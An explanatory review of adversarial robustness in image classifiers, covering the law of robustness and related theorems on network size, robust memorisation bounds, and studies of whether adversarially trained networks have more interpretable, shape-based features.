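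More recent networks provide better evidence, because researchers have tested them with AutoAttack. Lee and Chung's list of public models includes a version of ResNet-18 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 with additional images from a generative model. Its clean accuracy is 87.35% and its robust accuracy is 58.50% at 8/255. The wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues has about four times as many parameters, but its robust accuracy under the same test is 44.04%. Improvements in data and training made up for the difference in size. They helped larger networks even more. The method of Gowal and colleagues gave a robust accuracy of 63.38% with WRN-28-10 and 66.10% with the still larger WRN-70-16.

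## Why might robustness need more parameters than accuracy?

In the three-point example of the previous section, a straight line separates the points but not the squares of allowed changes around them. Mądry and colleagues use a similar drawing to explain why robustness takes a larger network. The number of parameters needed for robustness can grow as points are added. Put one class at (0, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0) and so on, and the other at (2, 1), (6, 1), (10, 1) and so on, and let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.6. The line at height 0.5 separates the points however many there are, and three numbers describe it. A robust boundary has to pass above every lower square and below every upper one, so it turns at almost every point.

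A deep network can produce a regular zigzag like this one with few parameters by repeating the same fold, but this doesn't work if the labels follow no pattern. The theorems that link robustness to size therefore concern either partly random labels or the hardest possible datasets.

### The law of robustness

Most of these theorems measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance its input moves. Suppose a network outputs +1 at the training points of one class and −1 at those of the other, and predicts the class from the sign. If its Lipschitz constant is *L*, an attacker has to move a training point a distance of at least 1/*L* to change the prediction.

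In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) asked how small the Lipschitz constant *L* can be for a network that has one hidden layer of *k* neurons and fits *n* random points on a sphere in *d* dimensions with random binary labels. About *n*/*d* neurons are enough to fit such data. They conjectured that *L* is at least of order $\sqrt{n/k}$ for any network that does so, which is $\sqrt{d}$ with the minimum of *n*/*d* neurons. To keep *L* constant as the problem grows, a network would need about one neuron per data point. That many neurons are enough, because each neuron can respond only in a small region around one training point and output that point's label there.

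Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks of two sizes on random data and recorded the largest gradient at several random points as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. As *d* increased, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with *n* neurons but, as they had predicted, grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ in networks with 10*n*/*d* neurons.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and most other models with adjustable parameters. Take *n* training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with *d*-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1, and a class of models with *p* parameters. With high probability over the draw of the data, every model *f* in the class satisfies

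$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\epsilon\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

where the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The noise level σ² is the average variance that remains in the label once the input is known. No model can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a model whose training error is lower has fitted some of the noise. ε is the amount by which it goes below that level (here it is not the perturbation budget).

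The theorem has three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for every bounded function *f* with Lipschitz constant *L* and every *t* ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} ,$$

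where *c* is a constant that depends on the distribution. In high dimensions, a smooth function of such an input is therefore close to its average almost everywhere. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which may be a better description of images that come in several classes.

### Why few parameters cannot fit noise smoothly

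The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips and the model must fit them exactly. It starts with one function, with Lipschitz constant *L*, chosen independently of the data. To fit the labels, this function must equal +1 at about half of the training inputs and −1 at the others. Its average cannot be close to both values, so by isoperimetry it takes at least one of them with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ on a random input. A fit requires an event this unlikely at about *n*/2 independent inputs, so its probability is at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent.

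Training can choose from many functions, so the next step is to count them. For a class of *N* functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their individual chances. This is the union bound:

$$N\,e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\log N-nd/L^2} .$$

A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but rounding each parameter to a fine enough grid barely changes the function. After rounding, log *N* is about *p*, up to a logarithmic factor. If *p* is much smaller than *nd*/*L*², it is therefore extremely unlikely that any function in the class fits the data. Solving for *L* gives the lower bound of $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

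For example, let *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 100, so *nd* is one million. The inputs have length about 1, and we ignore the constants.

| Parameters *p* | Lower bound on *L* | Corresponding distance 1/*L* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

A single function with *L* = 1 fits the labels with probability about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and 10,000 parameters provide only about $e^{10{,}000}$ functions. At *L* = 10, the probability for one function rises to $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is just high enough that a class of this size could contain a function that fits.

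The constants matter, however. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) gives a version of the theorem with every constant written out, in which a factor of ε/512 multiplies the square root. Even with ε = 1 and no logarithmic factor, the bound for 10,000 parameters falls from 10 to about 0.02. This bound is uninformative, because any function that equals +1 and −1 at two points of a unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Peter did not try to optimise the constants. At present the law describes how the bound scales with *n*, *d* and *p*, but does not give a usable number for a particular network.

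The rate of growth itself is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke store all *n* training points with their labels, and centre a smooth bump on each point:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n g(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)\,y_i ,$$

where *g* falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so no bump reaches another training point. The function fits every label, its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with *n* or *d*, and it takes *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, or 1,010,000 in the example. With fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto *p*/*n* dimensions. This brings them closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, and the Lipschitz constant rises to about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

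For a network with *D* layers, the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which, taken literally, favours using parameters for depth over width. But the dependence on depth almost vanishes when the layers together do not amplify their inputs too much, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that gains this advantage from depth.

### A comparison with MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST capacity experiment of Mądry and colleagues, but stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. Under their law, a smooth fit should take about *nd* parameters, or 47 million for MNIST's 60,000 training images (*n*) of 784 pixels each (*d*). Because images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to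 about 90% at roughly 2×10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3×10⁶. The classical rule of one parameter per data point predicts on the order of 10⁴.

They list several reasons for caution:

- Published estimates put the effective dimension of MNIST only slightly above 10, and it is unclear whether those estimates measure the right quantity. Data confined to a small region behave, for isoperimetry, as if they had more dimensions.
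- MNIST has no known noise level, so they treated the error of a few percent that good models make as noise.
- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images.
- The law uses Euclidean distance, whereas the experiment limited the change to each pixel.

The observed range also depends on how the networks were trained. Liu and colleagues successfully trained two small networks of the same family by raising the perturbation budget gradually. Judging by its layer sizes, the smaller one has about 50,000 weights outside its convolutional layers. That is a quarter of the size at which the jump occurred in the original experiment, and about one twentieth of the lowest prediction. The jump at 2×10⁵ parameters therefore seems to be the size at which one training method began to work, which the law does not cover.

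For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke started from 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. They assumed that the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the number of values, and multiplied it by the number of images to get 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters at the time, so they raised the possibility that good robust models did not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. One of the estimates they cite puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which would give 5.6×10⁸ parameters, a size robust networks had already reached.

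### Other data, other weights and classifiers

Nobody knows whether real images satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped this assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The lower bound then falls from $\sqrt{nd/p}$ to $\sqrt{n/p}$, or from 10 to 1 in the example with 10,000 data points and 10,000 parameters. On some distributions, about *n* parameters might therefore be enough for a smooth fit, but Wu and colleagues describe their condition as necessary, not sufficient. They consider it consistent with practice, since models with about 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ can robustly fit the roughly 10⁷ images of ImageNet. This comparison too uses only orders of magnitude, not measured Lipschitz constants.

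Their other result holds for models of any size. If a model fits the data below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $n^{1/d}$. As more points fill a bounded region, some with different noisy labels end up close together, and a function that fits both has to be steep between them. This hardly matters in high dimensions, since $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.1 for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. If the 60,000 MNIST digits filled only ten dimensions, the formula would give about 3, and adding parameters could not lower it.

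The limit on the size of the weights is necessary in general. A single real number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of data, and Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network that violates the law by varying one parameter. Their theorem did not settle the original conjecture about networks with one hidden layer, because that conjecture allowed weights of any size. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture for all piecewise-linear activation functions, including ReLU, up to one logarithmic factor.

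Shmalo's proof uses the fact that a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Each neuron produces a kink along one hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the function has Lipschitz constant *L*, its slope can change by at most 2*L* across a kink, which limits each neuron's contribution however large its original weights were. One can then rewrite the network with bounded coefficients and count functions as before. Provided there are no more kinks than data points, the bound depends on the number of distinct kinks in the final function, so adding neurons that duplicate or cancel one another does not make a smooth fit possible. For smooth activation functions, which have no kinks, the conjecture is still open at most widths.

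A more practical difficulty is that the Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier. Rescaling a network's class scores changes the constant without changing any decision. The constant also reflects the steepest point of the function, which may be far from any real image. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For a finite class of classifiers, under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, they proved that a classifier that fits the data below the noise level has a class stability of at most about

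$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} ,$$

as long as *d* is large. In the example above, that is 0.1 with 10,000 parameters and 1 with a million, which matches the distances in the table. This is stronger evidence about adversarial examples than the original law, because it limits the distance to the decision boundary for typical inputs.

Von Berg and colleagues also measured class stability on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, until the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They then estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary by attacking it with increasing strength until the network's prediction changed. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off, and convolutional networks showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. The experiment supports a link between size and stability,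 but the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had only about 50% test accuracy, and an average distance does not measure how many images would survive an attack of a fixed strength. In a separate test with artificial Gaussian data, width helped less when the data were more spread out, as the theory would suggest.

Peter's paper relaxes four assumptions of the universal law. If the data form a mixture of groups, the bound depends on the average of the groups' isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one, which the earlier argument used. A similar law holds for models with several outputs, such as one score per class. It also holds, given enough samples, when each input depends on the one before it. Finally, the paper extends the law to log-concave distributions, a broad family that includes some with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

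The log-concave result applies only while *p*, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61*n*. With 10,000 data points, this allows no more than about 158,000 parameters. In the 100-dimensional example, the theorem stops applying well before the million parameters at which a smooth fit should become possible. It shows that much smaller networks fail to fit the data smoothly, but not that a network needs all *nd* parameters. Peter proved that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

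### The cost of protecting every training point

Another group of theorems assumes no noise. These theorems concern how large a network must be to correctly label every training point and all inputs within a certain distance of it. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) calls this robust memorisation and studies it for fully connected ReLU networks.

They define the separation of a dataset as half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. If the protected radius exceeded the separation, two balls with different labels would overlap, and no classifier could get both right. The difficulty depends on the ratio

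$$\rho=\frac{\text{protected radius}}{\text{separation}},\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

Only the ratio matters, because enlarging the dataset and the radius together changes nothing that a rescaled first layer cannot undo.

Ordinary memorisation of *N* points takes about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. That can be fewer than one parameter per point because a single weight can encode information about many labels. Kim and colleagues found three ranges for the number of parameters sufficient for robust memorisation, leaving out logarithmic factors and the parameters that connect the network to its input.

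| Ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| From there to $1/(5\sqrt{d})$ | $N d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$, with an arbitrarily small error |
| Above $1/(5\sqrt{d})$ | $N d^2\rho^4$ |

In the first range, robustness needs no more parameters than accuracy. But for a dataset with the dimensions of MNIST, this range ends at a ratio of 1 in 8.4 million, which is too small to be useful in practice. The third range begins at 1 in 140.

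Kim and colleagues also proved that some datasets require a wide first layer. For suitable data, any network that achieves robust memorisation has at least

$$\rho^2\,\min(N-1,\,d)$$

neurons in its first hidden layer. With *d* = 784, *N* = 60,000 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 0.25 × 784 = 196 neurons. In a fully connected network, these have 196 × 784, or about 154,000, incoming weights. At ρ = 0.1 the bound is only 8 neurons, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 636.

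A simple dataset shows where the formula comes from. One class contains only the all-black image, and the other contains *d* images that each have a single white pixel of value 1. The separation is therefore 1/2, and the protected radius is ρ/2. If the first layer has *m* < *d* neurons, there is a subspace of at least *d* − *m* dimensions in which the input can change without affecting any neuron. If such a change leads from the ball around the black image to the ball around a one-pixel image, the network gives the same output at both points. To prevent this, every one-pixel image must be at least ρ away from the subspace. But the squared distances of the *d* one-pixel images from the subspace add up to at most *m*, so at least one squared distance is at most *m*/*d*. Therefore ρ² ≤ *m*/*d*, and the layer needs at least ρ²*d* neurons.

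The requirement is stricter if the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, as in most of the experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For any ratio above 0.5, the first layer then needs the full min(*N* − 1, *d*) neurons, which is 784 in the example.

These are worst-case results, and photographs or digits may be much easier. The number of neurons also differs from the number of parameters in a convolutional network, because the network applies the same filter at every position. Galloway and colleagues examined a robust MNIST network with three active first-layer filters. Applied at all 784 positions, those filters produce 2,352 outputs from few parameters, far more outputs than the bound requires.

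The theorems also leave a wide gap between the number of parameters that is necessary and the number that is sufficient. For the MNIST-sized example at ρ = 0.5, the lower bound is on the order of 10⁵ parameters, mostly from the first layer, and the upper bound is about 2.3×10⁹ before logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow with ρ, but the number of parameters actually needed could be almost anywhere between them.

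### Networks that do not fit the noise

The universal law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, so a small network may still be smooth if it does not fit the noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled, and there is no reason to fit a classifier to those labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and that experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter on overfitting in adversarial training have confirmed the benefit of stopping early.

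Network size still matters when training stops early. Lee and Chung took each network from its best epoch, and their larger architectures still left far fewer training images robustly unlearnable. If those networks had not yet fitted the noise, the law of robustness cannot explain the difference. Real images may also require a complicated boundary even without noisy labels, as in the zigzag example.

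Fitting the noise smoothly would not produce robustness on new images either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied the gap between a model's squared error under attack on new data and on training data. Let *r* be the radius of the attack. For a model with Lipschitz constant *L* and a training error of σ² − ε on unchanged inputs, they proved that

$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\epsilon}+Lr\big)^2 .$$

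Suppose the labels are coin flips, so σ² = 1, and a model with *L* = 1 reaches a training error of 0.5. An attack of radius 0.1 can raise its training error to at most 0.65. Its error on new data is at least 1, because nothing can predict a coin flip, so the gap between the attacked training error and the error on new data is at least 0.35. This guaranteed gap is larger for smoother models, because smoothness protects the memorised labels as well as the correct ones.

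More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Their bound over all smooth functions has order $n^{1/d}$, the same order that Wu and colleagues obtained. Their bound over only those functions with a small error under attack also depends on the attack radius. Neither bound directly includes the number of parameters, so their work connects smoothness to robustness on new data but does not show that a larger network will generalise better.

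Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness, even where the law applies. Peter describes 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. By their measure of sensitivity, this model was not robust at any size. A model based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by its linear response to small weight changes, became robust with about *nd* parameters if its activation function was suitable. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent tends to find classifiers with a large distance to the decision boundary. The lower bounds, by contrast, hold for every function in the class, however training finds it, including by imitating a larger network.

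The theorems also do not constrain which features a robust network uses. Bubeck and Sellke's sum of bumps is about as smooth as a function that fits random labels can be, but each bump depends only on the distance to one stored training point. On random data, a new input is almost always more than 1 away from every training point, so the function outputs zero. The function is robust on the training set and has the number of parameters that the law requires, but it has no features that would help to recognise a new image.

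## Are robust features easier for people to understand, and does network size change that?

Adversarial training on images usually produces features that people can recognise, although robustness does not guarantee this. Most experiments on this compare an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, so they isolate the effect of training but do not test the effect of network size.

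### Gradients, inverted images and human tests

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, an early version of their paper on robustness and accuracy, reported that robust networks have unusually readable gradients. They only rescaled the gradient images and clipped extreme values. The strong values followed edges and other visible parts of the object in adversarially trained networks, but looked like noise in ordinary networks.

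Tsipras and colleagues also let PGD change an image by far more than the training budget allowed. With an ordinary network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With a robust network, it often looked like a picture of another class. This makes it less likely that the robust networks only appeared robust because misleading gradients made the attack fail. They described their gradient experiments as exploratory.

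Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, suggest that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the image manifold, the set of inputs that look like real images. They also found that networks with more interpretable gradients tended to be less accurate. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether gradients aligned with human perception make classifiers more robust. They trained classifiers with an objective that directly rewards such gradients, and robustness improved significantly.

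More robust classifiers do not always have more readable gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares the gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers with an independent estimate of the direction that would make each image more typical of the data. Under all three methods of robust training, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined.

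Engstrom and colleagues applied feature inversion to an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, both trained on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The method alters one photograph so that the network's representation of it matches that of a second photograph, the target. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph often still looked like the original, while with the robust network it looked like the target, though not in every detail. The method even worked for photographs of classes absent from training.

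A robust network's representation changes little when the image changes little, which might be enough to explain why a close match requires a visible change. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting the size of the image change. The robust network's representations stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the training budget, so the effect of training extended well beyond the small changes it had covered.

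They also used feature visualisation to examine single components of the representation. In the ordinary network, maximising a component usually gave patterns that meant nothing to a person. In the robust network, maximising a given component produced the same recognisable feature, such as stripes, from different starting images. The feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most. Researchers can get neater pictures from ordinary networks by adding constraints to the search, but the neatness may then come from the constraints.

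Claims that robust networks are aligned with human perception rest mostly on visualisations like these, as the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people's understanding directly. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic ones from feature visualisation. The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks, and 30 people judged each unit.

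One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When the examples were synthetic, people predicted its units significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. When the examples were real photographs, scores rose to around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Adversarial training made the units easier to visualise, but there is little sign that it helped people who saw real examples.

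### Transfer to new tasks, and the effect of width

If robust features describe images in general terms, they should be useful for tasks the network was not trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), using classifiers trained on ImageNet. They kept each network fixed up to the penultimate layer and trained a new linear classifier on that layer's output for each of 12 other datasets.

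The best robust network did better than the best ordinary one on 11 of the 12 datasets, although robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. The robust network's accuracy was 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary one, and 81.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.1%. On the other datasets the gap was about six points at most. Each figure is the best result over several architectures and settings, and there was one more setting to tune for the robust networks, the training budget. That may explain some of the small gaps, but not the two large ones. When Salman and colleagues retrained all the weights on the new task, the robust networks were still ahead on 10 datasets, by about three points or less.

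The large gains on CIFAR may reflect the coarseness of robust features. A network trained to ignore small differences loses less when images contain little fine detail, and CIFAR images, which are only 32 pixels wide, contain little even after enlargement to ImageNet size. The best training budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were about ten times those for most of the other datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other datasets' images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, transfer accuracy depended on the budget in almost the same way as for CIFAR.

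Salman and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s at normal, double and quadruple width. As width increased, the transfer accuracy of ordinary networks levelled off or fell, while that of robust networks kept rising. The networks had the same depth and were trained on the same ImageNet data, so the comparison separates the effect of size from those of architecture and data unusually well. The researchers were able to test fewer training budgets for the widest network, so a finer search might have increased its advantage.

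Wider robust networks may transfer better mostly because they are more accurate in general, so better transfer does not necessarily mean more recognisable features. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested the same networks at an $\ell_2$ training budget of 3. Doubling the width of the ResNet-50 raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 62.8% to 66.9%, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 38.9% to 41.7%. Among six architectures that Salman and colleagues trained at this budget, ImageNet accuracy almost completely predicted transfer to CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97).

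### Simple parts and a reliance on shape

Adversarial training makes a network give up some features that ordinary training would use. The calculation that explained the collapse of linear classifiers also shows which ones. Let $\mu_i$ be half the difference between the class means at pixel *i*, and let all weights start at zero. Under an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε, giving that pixel a small weight lowers the loss only if

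$$|\mu_i|>\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a pixel averages 0.5 in one class and 0.4 in the other, so $|\mu_i|$ is 0.05. With a budget of 0.1, adversarial training gives that pixel no weight, even if thousands of pixels like it would together be nearly conclusive evidence of the class.

Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7. The robust classifier used only pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold, while the ordinary one gave weight even to background pixels. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels performed similarly to adversarial training.

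Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, looked for a similar change in deep networks. They compared ordinary and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, three convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. One test used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Of the pictures each network labelled by either shape or texture, they measured the share labelled by shape. They also measured accuracy on silhouettes and on photographs cut into squares and rearranged, using only images that both versions had classified correctly before they were altered. Each cell of the table gives the value for the ordinary network, then the robust one.

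| Measure | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices based on shape | 26%, 65% | 25%, 66% | 22%, 70% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7%, 9.3% | 10.2%, 24.1% | 4.0%, 22.3% |
| Accuracy on rearranged photographs | 34.6%, 16.9% | 49.7%, 31.2% | 58.0%, 34.5% |
| Average roughness of filters | 110.2, 63.6 | 36.5, 22.8 | 18.4, 20.0 |

The robust networks relied much more on shape. Rearranging the squares, which destroys the shape, also hurt them more. GoogLeNet has about 7 million parameters and AlexNet about 60 million, yet their robust versions chose shape almost equally often. Relying on shape therefore doesn't seem to require many parameters, although the two designs differ in many other ways.

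The last row shows how sharply the weights in a filter change from one position to the next. Smooth filters average out fine noise. Random noise in the image made the first layer's output rougher in the ordinary AlexNet but hardly changed it in the robust one. The robust ResNet-50's filters were slightly rougher on average than the ordinary version's, so adversarial training does not always produce smoother filters.

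Chen and colleagues then examined what individual units detect. They used Network Dissection, which gives each unit the label whose human-marked image regions overlap most with the areas where the unit is active. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the ordinary one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors. Units in robust networks also responded to fewer concepts, 22.4 on average compared with 26.1 in ordinary networks.

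The robust AlexNet relies more on shape than the ordinary one, even though it has more texture detectors. To study this, Chen and colleagues switched off channels one at a time and counted the decisions that changed. A channel is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across an image. In the ordinary AlexNet, switching off a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture-based decisions as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of each. Texture detectors can contribute to shape recognition because later layers can combine simple patterns into shapes. For example, a detector for circular patterns can help a network recognise a clock or a wheel by its outline.

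This also helps reconcile the object detector counts with the inverted images. Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed recognisable objects from the whole penultimate layer, whereas Network Dissection labels one channel at a time. A robust network can contain enough information to reconstruct a dog even if few of its channels detect dogs. Similarly, the small CIFAR-10 network of Galloway and colleagues had filters that were easy to name but detected only colours and edges.

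Robust networks use some simple features that people would not rely on. Carletti and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with a square of its average colour. A robust ResNet-18 labelled up to 17.6% of these squares correctly, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary version and 10% for guessing. They also drew a coloured frame five pixels wide around ImageNet photographs, covering less than 9% of each picture. The robust networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as the ordinary ones, although a person would ignore the frame.

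Chen and colleagues connect these findings to capacity. If each unit in a robust network computes a more restricted function, the network needs more units to match the range of functions in an ordinary one. This would fit with the observation that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. However, they did not vary the size of any architecture, so their experiments do not directly test this explanation.

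### Duplicate channels and similar layers

Carletti and colleagues found a second way in which robust networks may get less out of each unit. They compared channels *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern of activity:

$$\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} .$$

They grouped channels with a similarity above 0.95 and counted each group as one effective channel. For instance, if 24 of a layer's 64 channels form eight groups of three and the others are all distinct, the layer has 48 effective channels. Robust networks had more duplicate channels than ordinary ones, and the number of duplicates increased with robustness.

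Robust networks also had more channels that were active almost everywhere in every image. ReLU changes only negative values, so it does almost nothing in such a channel, and the layer behaves more like a linear function. This limits what the network can compute. Carletti and colleagues infer from the duplicate and constantly active channels that robust networks have less effective capacity. They suggest that this makes complex concepts harder to represent and leads the networks to rely on simple features such as colour.

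Both accounts imply that a robust network needs more units to represent the same number of distinct features, either because each unit represents fewer features (Chen and colleagues) or because several units represent the same one (Carletti and colleagues). A small network has fewer units available for this.

But the duplicates were most common in the widest networks, which had the most spare capacity. Ordinary wide networks also had more duplicates than ordinary narrow ones. Some of the duplication may therefore be a result of spare capacity rather than robustness. Copying a channel is also a poor defence, because an attack on the image changes identical copies in the same way. It remains unclear why wider networks are more robust despite this duplication.

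Robust networks do not use all the information they retain. Carletti and colleagues froze the earlier layers of a robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and retrained its last layer on clean images. At an $\ell_2$ training budget of 2, clean accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.2%, while robust accuracy fell from 33.4% to 20.4%. The earlier layers must have contained useful non-robust features that the original last layer had mostly not used. Part of the network's capacity was therefore used for features that contributed little to its robust decisions.

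Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, varied both width and the training budget. They used wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared every pair of layers within each network. Let each row of *X* contain one layer's activity for one image, and let *Y* contain the activity of another layer for the same images, with the average of each column set to zero. The similarity of the two layers is

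$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is close to 1 if the two layers arrange the images in nearly the same way relative to one another, and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

In ordinary networks, layers were similar within blocks and different between them, which suggests that separate parts of the network do different work. In robust networks, even distant layers were similar. Raising the training budget or making the network narrower strengthened this pattern. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that a larger budget makes the task more complex and so lowers the network's capacity relative to it.

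Width had only a small effect, however. Increasing capacity tenfold did not substantially change the pattern, and the differences between widths mostly disappeared at large budgets. If narrowing a network does act like raising its budget, a small network's gradients might also be most readable at a lower budget than a large network's. Testing this would require measuring gradient readability at several widths and budgets.

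### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that more capable models can be easier to understand. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* sets out the idea, with the caveat that it is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views. On this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, until performance reaches about human level. Beyond that point, the concepts may still be crisp but no longer be ones people have, so the models become harder to interpret again.

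In the post's example, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is more interpretable than AlexNet. It is also the better classifier, despite having far fewer parameters, so the example links interpretability to performance and gives no reason to expect that adding parameters alone will help.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested people and found that interpretability did not improve with scale. Their networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 design with 89 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were harder. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict interpretability scores with real photographs, and more accurate networks tended to score lower with synthetic images.

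Only some of the comparisons among these networks isolate size:

| Networks compared | Main differences |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 | Width |
| GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B | Size, architecture and training method |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 | Training data and training objective |
| ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training |

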